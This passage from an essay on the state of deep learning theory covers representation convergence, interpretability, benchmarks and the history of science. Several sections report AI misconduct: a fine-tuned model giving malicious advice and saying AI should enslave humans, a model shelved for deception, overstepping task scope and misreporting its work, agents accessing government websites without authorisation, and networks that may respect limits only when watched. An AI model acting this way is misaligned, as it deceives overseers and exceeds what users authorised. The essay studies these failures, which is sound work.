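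*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that at least part of this fall comes from scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are much closer. Scale can't explain all of it, because pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the set, agreement between vision and language held steady. The two kinds of network seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently.

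When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning benchmarks, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between agreement and general knowledge was 0.66 across newer language models, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Agreement did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. Agreement between vision and language reached just over 30%, against roughly 50% for two networks of the same kind.

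Training data may matter more than size for how closely the representations of separately trained networks agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million weights, trained on the text that accompanies images on the web, agreed better with vision networks than a language model with 72 billion weights did. The paper also examines when such networks must learn the same representation, and notes that the closest earlier proof covers only deep linear networks.

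One regularity that theorists can explain more fully is that, at the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to gather all the examples of a class around one point and to space the points for different classes equally. They have shown that, with the usual loss and a little weight decay, this arrangement minimizes the training objective. However, the arrangement is the same for any set of classes, so it doesn't show which features the network used to tell them apart.

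### Interpreting large language models

Mechanistic interpretability has moved well beyond toy tasks. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of features from a Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In 2025, the company's researchers traced chains of features through a later Claude model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

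Some recent results suggest that different networks learn shared structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the internal direction that most increases a network's tendency to produce it. These directions mostly match between language and vision networks after a rotation. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision-language model's representation of one part of an image changed which object the second model reported there. This intervention is better evidence of shared structure than a similarity score.

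Even so, Simon and colleagues describe the field in 2026 as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on mathematical laws. Researchers usually assume that features correspond to directions, that only a few are active at once, and that computations occur in identifiable parts of the network, but nobody has derived when these assumptions hold. The multiplication networks show why this matters, because their method looked hopelessly complicated until someone found the right way to describe it. Nobody knows the right way to describe what networks learn from language.

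Most studies also start with a trained network. They can show that this network uses a certain feature, but not that training had to produce it or that the next version will have it. To predict which features a network will learn, researchers would have to connect features to the data. For a simple example, language models arrange the months of the year roughly in a circle. If how often two months appear near each other in the data depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the strongest patterns in a table of these frequencies are typically a sine and a cosine with a period of one year. Using these two patterns as coordinates puts the months on a circle. Simon and colleagues cite several studies that relate the geometry of features to correlations in the data. So far this works for small groups of related words, which is far from predicting the features a model uses to answer a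 medical question.

### The theories on the six tests

The hierarchical model passes the test of derivation and predicts how much data networks need, but only for artificial strings. Convergence and most interpretability results are observations, so a theory would have to explain them. The other three accounts do better on some tests:

| Test | Diffusion pictures | Modular addition | Singular learning theory |
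|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation from a stated description | Mostly passes. The formula follows from two assumptions, but the patch size is measured. | Mostly passes for simplified two-layer networks | Passes for an ideal Bayesian learner, but not for gradient descent |
| Prediction before measurement | Passes for individual pictures, once the patch size is calibrated | Partly passes. Researchers found the method first, but the theory relates each unit's frequency to its starting weights. | Weak, because $\lambda$ has to be estimated from the network |
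| Correct answers about interventions | Passes for joining the edges of the picture | Passes for removing frequencies | Weak. Most of the evidence is correlation. |
| A stated range of validity | Mostly passes. It should get worse when distant pixels matter, and it does. | Partly passes. The proofs state their conditions, but other settings can produce other mechanisms. | Partly passes. It is exact only with unlimited data. |
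| Scope across systems | Two architectures and four collections of small images | Extends to multiplication, but not to ordinary data | Applies in principle to any network |
| Use in place of trial and error | Little so far | Little so far | Little so far |

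## Whether a general theory is possible and whether it is needed

Theorists can explain how a small network adds numbers or why a diffusion network draws trousers with three legs. Sceptics doubt that anyone will explain a large language model in the same way. Some think it is impossible, and others think it is unnecessary because engineers have managed without such an explanation so far.

### Decades of effort

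People have worked on the theory of learning machines since the 1950s without finding a general theory, but Simon and colleagues argue that this doesn't show none exists. They point out that networks that work well are recent, and that theorists couldn't have studied some of their behaviour, such as the apparent convergence of their representations, until companies had built large ones. The field has also drawn in physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

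Fluid dynamics took even longer. Navier published the equations for viscous fluids in 1822, but Osborne Reynolds didn't show how to predict when flow in a pipe turns turbulent until 1883, and physicists still have no complete theory of turbulence.

But a hopeless project would also be slow, so it is more informative to ask whether the results build on one another. The LessWrong critic who wrote *Quick paper review* changed their mind about this within days. The critic had thought of µP as the achievement of one exceptional person, Greg Yang. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes the earlier work that led to it. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a very wide network with one hidden layer and random weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process. Later, a team at Google Brain studied how signals change as they pass through many layers of random weights. After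 50 layers, a signal multiplied by 1.1 at each layer is 117 times as large, while one multiplied by 0.9 has shrunk to 0.5% of its original size. Yang collaborated with members of that team, and his work grew out of theirs.

The critic concluded that at least one tradition in deep learning theory had progressed cumulatively and made predictions that experiments confirmed. But in the critic's view, a theory that explains generalisation, the success of particular architectures and the choice of features is still "far from established".

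One reader of the first post instead concluded from the failures that the missing explanation was probably in the data, since theories of training had become impressive but still had little to do with the best language models. The critic answered that theorists already had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and asked why there should be an adequate explanation at all. Nobody has a good answer yet. The random-label experiments prove that something about natural data matters, but it could be a long list of unrelated facts about pictures and language.

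### Too many weights

Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model is a long way off. Until then they expect "local theories" of its parts, and they point out that some are already in use. Applications include the rules for scaling hyperparameters, optimisers that came out of theoretical work, and methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Some of these methods treat the trained network as linear in its weights, as the tangent kernel theory does, so that researchers can estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

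A network's size doesn't by itself rule out a general theory, since a litre of air contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules and obeys a simple law. But oxygen molecules are interchangeable, while the weights of a network store different things. The reader who wanted a theory of data also pointed out that very different substances behave alike as gases, but the force needed to break a steel bar depends on the flaws in that particular bar.

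Compression results suggest how much of a network is particular to it. The files that Qiu and colleagues described took about one bit per weight, which for a network with a billion weights is 125 megabytes, as much as the text of a hundred long novels. A shorter file may exist, but a theory that fits in a textbook probably can't contain everything a large network has learned. It could still explain how networks learn, just as the theory of evolution explains how species arise without containing their genomes.

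### Physics, biology and psychology

What most people want to know about an AI system is what it can do and whether it will behave. A theory of weights and gradients may be too zoomed in to help. Simon and colleagues answer with a division of labour:

| Level | What people study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics (learning mechanics) | How training changes the weights and the loss | Sharpness levels off at $2/\eta$ |
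| Biology (mechanistic interpretability) | Features and computations in a trained network | A network adds numbers by adding angles |
| Psychology | Capabilities, personality and goals | How often a network goes beyond what its user authorised |

They expect all three to be necessary, with biology connecting the other two. They also compare learning mechanics to the theory of evolution, because a network's internal mechanisms may make most sense to someone who knows how training produced them.

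This plan is sensible, but most of the connections between levels are missing. Even in the older sciences, a lower level limits what can happen at a higher one but doesn't determine it. Chemistry, for example, limits how fast a nerve can fire, but nobody uses it to work out whether a person is honest.

*Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), illustrates what connecting the psychology, biology and physics of networks would involve. They fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. This finding belongs to the psychology of networks. A biologist of networks would look for the features that the fine-tuning strengthened. A physicist would have to derive why gradient descent strengthened them when a narrower change, affecting only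 code, could presumably also have lowered the loss.

*Quick paper review* mainly criticizes the scope of learning mechanics. It argues that even if learning mechanics succeeds, it won't reveal the algorithms a particular network has learned or let anyone audit that network, so the theory would fall short of the "scientific theory of deep learning" in the title of Simon and colleagues' paper.

It seems too strict to deny the name "theory" to an account that has to be combined with observations. Fluid dynamics is a theory of the atmosphere, even though meteorologists also need observations to work out today's weather. An auditor will always need measurements of the network in question, and Simon and colleagues themselves say that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. At best, the theory could show which measurements to trust, for instance by establishing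 when features correspond to directions in activation space.

Even that is only a hope for now. A commenter on the critic's second post said that µP only keeps the size of a network's internal signals stable, and that this seems unlikely to lead to a deep understanding of safety. The critic agreed that safety is probably not µP's main application.

### One theory or many

Some philosophers doubt that even physics has the unity people ask of deep learning. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argued that a patchwork of laws governs nature, each holding in its own domain. Her example, borrowed from Otto Neurath, is a banknote carried by the wind across a square in Vienna. Nobody has a model of the forces on the banknote, and she saw no reason to assume that Newtonian mechanics covers it. In her view, laws hold where some arrangement keeps conditions stable enough, as in the solar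 system or a well-shielded experiment.

Many regularities in deep learning fit that description. Sharpness settles at a calculable value if training uses all the data at every step, and the constants of a scaling law hold for one kind of text and one way of training. But Cartwright's more radical doubt about whether the basic law applies at all outside the laboratory doesn't arise in deep learning, because a computer carries out the update rule at every step of every training run.

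Biology may be a closer comparison. In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995), John Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own. He held that some generalisations about living things are really mathematics, physics or chemistry, and that the rest describe what evolution happened to produce but might not have. For example, Mendel's rule that a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene half the time fails in some male fruit flies, which pass on a particular chromosome to more than 95% of their offspring. According to Beatty, biologists therefore tend to have several mechanisms for the same kind of phenomenon and argue about how many cases each one covers.

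Beatty's distinction applies well to deep learning. Gradient descent diverges in a bowl whose curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is a mathematical fact. Sharpness rises to this value in ordinary networks but not in very wide, lazy ones, so whether it does depends on what engineers choose to build. Language models arrange the months in a circle, but this depends on how people write about months. The competing explanations of Muon's success look much like a dispute among biologists, since each may be right about some cases.

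In practice, fluid dynamics also uses different approximations in different conditions. Oceanographers use one balance of forces in the middle of an ocean and a different one near its western coast. These belong to one theory because both are simplifications of the same equations, and the Rossby number shows roughly where to switch. Lazy training and feature learning are connected in this way, and Chizat and colleagues' number $R$ plays a similar role to the Rossby number. Few other results in deep learning are connected like this. Nobody can calculate how training at the edge of stability affects a scaling exponent, or how either affects what the network learns.

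The study of training therefore looks like fluid dynamics at an early stage, while the study of what networks learn looks more like biology and may stay that way. Deep learning researchers do have one advantage over biologists. Stephen Jay Gould wondered what would happen if the history of life could be rerun, which biologists can do only on a small scale, with organisms such as bacteria. A deep learning researcher can train a small network a hundred times from different starting weights and count how often the same feature appears. A regularity that isn't inevitable is much more useful when researchers know how easily it could have been different.

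### Engineering before theory

LeCun made the best-known case that engineers don't have to wait for theory. His examples included the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane, radio and the computer. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only after it has become important in practice.

The history of the steam engine mostly supports his view. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Cold water condensed steam in a cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of heat engines 112 years later, and engineers improved the engine a great deal before then. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) describes an engine that John Smeaton designed from careful measurements and erected in 1775. It produced 72 horsepower, compared with a combined 60 for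 the engines it replaced, and burned about 60% as much coal. Arthur Woolf later spent years developing a two-cylinder engine by trial and error, and it performed better than Watt's. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), it soon lost its lead in Cornwall as other engineers made small improvements to Watt's design.

Gilbert objected to LeCun's list in his exchange with VentureBeat, saying that this sort of engineering was historically built on natural science, so people understood the underlying mechanisms. He is partly right about steam too. The historian Eugene Ferguson calls the seventeenth-century science of atmospheric pressure "an indispensable prerequisite of the Newcomen engine", though he agrees that nobody clearly understood the thermodynamics until around 1860.

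Simple calculations show what each science contributed. The atmosphere presses on every square metre with about 101,000 newtons, so it can push a piston half a metre across with about 20,000 newtons, enough to lift two tonnes. That follows from the science Newcomen's generation had. It gives no idea how much coal the engine will burn. Carnot's insight was that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which an engine works. Later physicists turned this into a formula:

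$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of 21% for an engine with steam at 373 kelvin and surroundings at 293. Newcomen's engines converted less than 1% of the coal's energy into work. An engineer with the formula would have known how much improvement was possible, and that a higher temperature could raise the limit but a different fluid in the cylinder couldn't. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although he had to depart from it to make the engine run.

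Deep learning is in a position similar to that of Newcomen, who built his steam engine before thermodynamics was developed. Engineers needed existing calculus and statistics to build neural networks, but the theory that would show how good a network can get, and which changes are pointless, is mostly still to come.

With flight, the theory lagged less, and the interesting part is what the Wright brothers used in its place. Engineers of their day calculated lift from a formula:

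$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

$S$ is the area of the wing, $V$ the speed of the air and $C_L$ a number for the wing's shape, which people had to measure. The accepted value of the constant $k$ was 0.005 in the units of the time, and it went back to the same Smeaton who improved the steam engine. In 1901 the brothers' glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They worked out from their own measurements that $k$ was about 0.0033, so the accepted value overstated lift by half. They also tested some 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel, and they flew in 1903. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky derived the lift of a wing from the circulation of air around it at about the same time, but Ludwig Prandtl's practical theory for wings of finite length came only in 1918.

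LeCun's airplane example supports his opponents as much as it supports him. The airplane did come before most of the theory of flight, but the Wrights succeeded through controlled measurement and a formula with fitted constants, which is close to the "better empiricism" that Rahimi and Recht asked for.

His list also has a selection problem, since it contains only machines that worked. It leaves out failures such as the alchemists, who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. With a theory of the elements, they would have known that no chemical reaction could do it.

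LeCun also worried that insisting on theory does damage. He blamed it for the ten years or more in which researchers neglected neural networks because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. That is a good reason not to reject methods that work before anyone can explain them, but it doesn't justify giving up on an explanation, and LeCun himself organised workshops to find one. Gilbert's dam example is also a better argument about the future than about history, because nobody wants to test whether a large dam is sound by filling it.

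### What benchmarks do instead

Machine learning partly replaces theory with a method that Moritz Hardt calls "one simple trick" (*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2025). Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their networks on the test set. The American defence research agency DARPA made this standard practice in the late 1980s, when its officials needed a way to judge whether the projects they funded were making progress (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025).

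Under the rules of statistics, a test set is reliable only if people don't keep adjusting their networks to it. Machine learning benchmarks worked even though researchers put their test sets online and competed over them for years. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt explains that the ranking of networks carries over from one dataset to another, even though their scores don't, even when the datasets are similar. Networks that did well on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 mostly also did well on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material as unlike ImageNet as they could make it apart from its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

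This helps explain how the field has got so far by trial and error. If rankings hadn't carried over from one dataset to another, each improvement would have been good for only one dataset. But the fact that they do carry over is an empirical regularity that a theory ought to explain.

Hardt thinks benchmark rankings are becoming less reliable. Language models train on much of the internet, so one may do better on a test just because its training text contained more material like the test. Developers now also combine many tasks into a single ranking, which makes the order depend on which networks are included. For example, suppose network A beats network B on three tasks out of five. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a weaker network, C, is added. It comes last on those three tasks, but on the other two it finishes behind B and ahead of A. A's average rank worsens to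 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, though neither A nor B has changed.

Networks are hardest to evaluate when they are better than the people grading them. Developers can use other networks as judges, but these favour answers like their own. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a few answers graded by people. But when the network being judged is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction cuts the human grading needed by at most half.

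Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what anyone may conclude from a benchmark score. If the test examples are numerous, independent of the network and drawn at random from a single source, the score estimates the average error on new examples from that source. Any further conclusion needs further assumptions, which must be defended separately. In one of their cases, a government could use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting system only if its scores reflected the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. The network that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones would have given a coastal city no warning of a Category 5 storm, and the usual scores did not reveal this weakness.

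### A network that failed its tests

Developers also learn how a language model behaves mainly by testing it after training. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting what it had done.

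To predict the result that surprised OpenAI, a theorist would have had to calculate whether these two rates would go up or down, given the changes to the data, the rewards and the size of the network. That prediction would have been useful even if it didn't include how much the rates would change.

Part of the calculation might be easy. OpenAI said that the network had become more persistent at completing tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that training gives a reward of 1 for finishing a task, 0.3 for stopping to ask permission, and −2 if a grader catches the network overstepping. If graders catch 10% of cases, the average reward for overstepping is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.7$, so training favours it. Asking has a higher average reward only if graders catch more than about 23% of cases.

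The rest is much harder. With very good graders, a network could learn to respect limits always, or only when someone is likely to notice. Both would earn the same reward in training. To predict which one gradient descent reaches, and how the network then behaves on tasks unlike the training tasks, a theorist would have to explain how conduct generalises, rather than how labelling does. No existing theory comes close to this. Scaling laws predict a network's loss, which is very little help in judging its honesty.

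Testing arguably worked, since OpenAI found the problem before customers did, but the company had to train the whole network first. Some failures also happen before any release. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced networks after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

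Tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. If a network passes all of 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. If it performs a million tasks a day, it could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they don't if the network can detect when it is being tested.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles such problems, using measures that include sandboxes (isolated environments for running a network), alignment tests and close monitoring. People take such precautions when they expect surprises. A theory wouldn't make them unnecessary, since aircraft makers still test every new design, but it could let developers calculate most of what a test will show, as aircraft makers already can.

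Regulators need a general theory more than developers do. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make it. Anyone who made the decision instead would need some basis for it, and Simon and colleagues point out that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

### If AI writes the theory

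In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that people should work on a theory of deep learning rather than wait for AI systems to find one. They said that theory is already useful, that AI working alone seemed unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly, and that breakthroughs were more likely to come from human scientists working with AI. They added that people who have to oversee AI will want a theory they can read.

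How far AI can get on its own depends partly on whether anyone can state the problem. A mathematician can give an AI system a precise conjecture to prove, but theorists of deep learning often don't know what to prove, and finding the right statement is most of the work. They have no agreed definition of a feature, no precise meaning for "simple", and no exact version of the hypothesis that real networks approximate infinite ones.

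That may not hold AI back for long. Deep learning is one of the few sciences whose experiments run entirely on computers, so an AI system could propose a law, train a thousand small networks to test it, and revise it without waiting for a person. If this works well, AI may depend on human scientists much less than Simon and colleagues expect.

Such a theory might be hard to read. A proof found by AI could run to ten million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At five seconds a line, a person working full time would need about seven years to read it. But someone might later find a much shorter version, so the length of an AI's first proof may be a poor measure of how difficult its ideas are.

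A theory with an unreadable proof could still pass all six tests. A computer can check the derivation, researchers can test the predictions and interventions with experiments, and an engineer can use a calculated learning rate without following the argument behind it. The theory would fail only Simon and colleagues' requirement that a theory be intuitive.

But the computer checks only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Somebody still has to read the assumptions to find out whether they describe real networks. The assumptions can be short even when the proof is very long, just as Fermat's last theorem takes one line to state.

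It would be much worse if the statement of the theory were unreadable too, for instance if the theory were another network, trained to predict how training runs turn out. It might be accurate on familiar kinds of training run and save engineers a great deal of work. But like a network that forecasts the weather, it would have no derivation and no stated range of validity, so nobody could tell in advance which new architectures it would get wrong.
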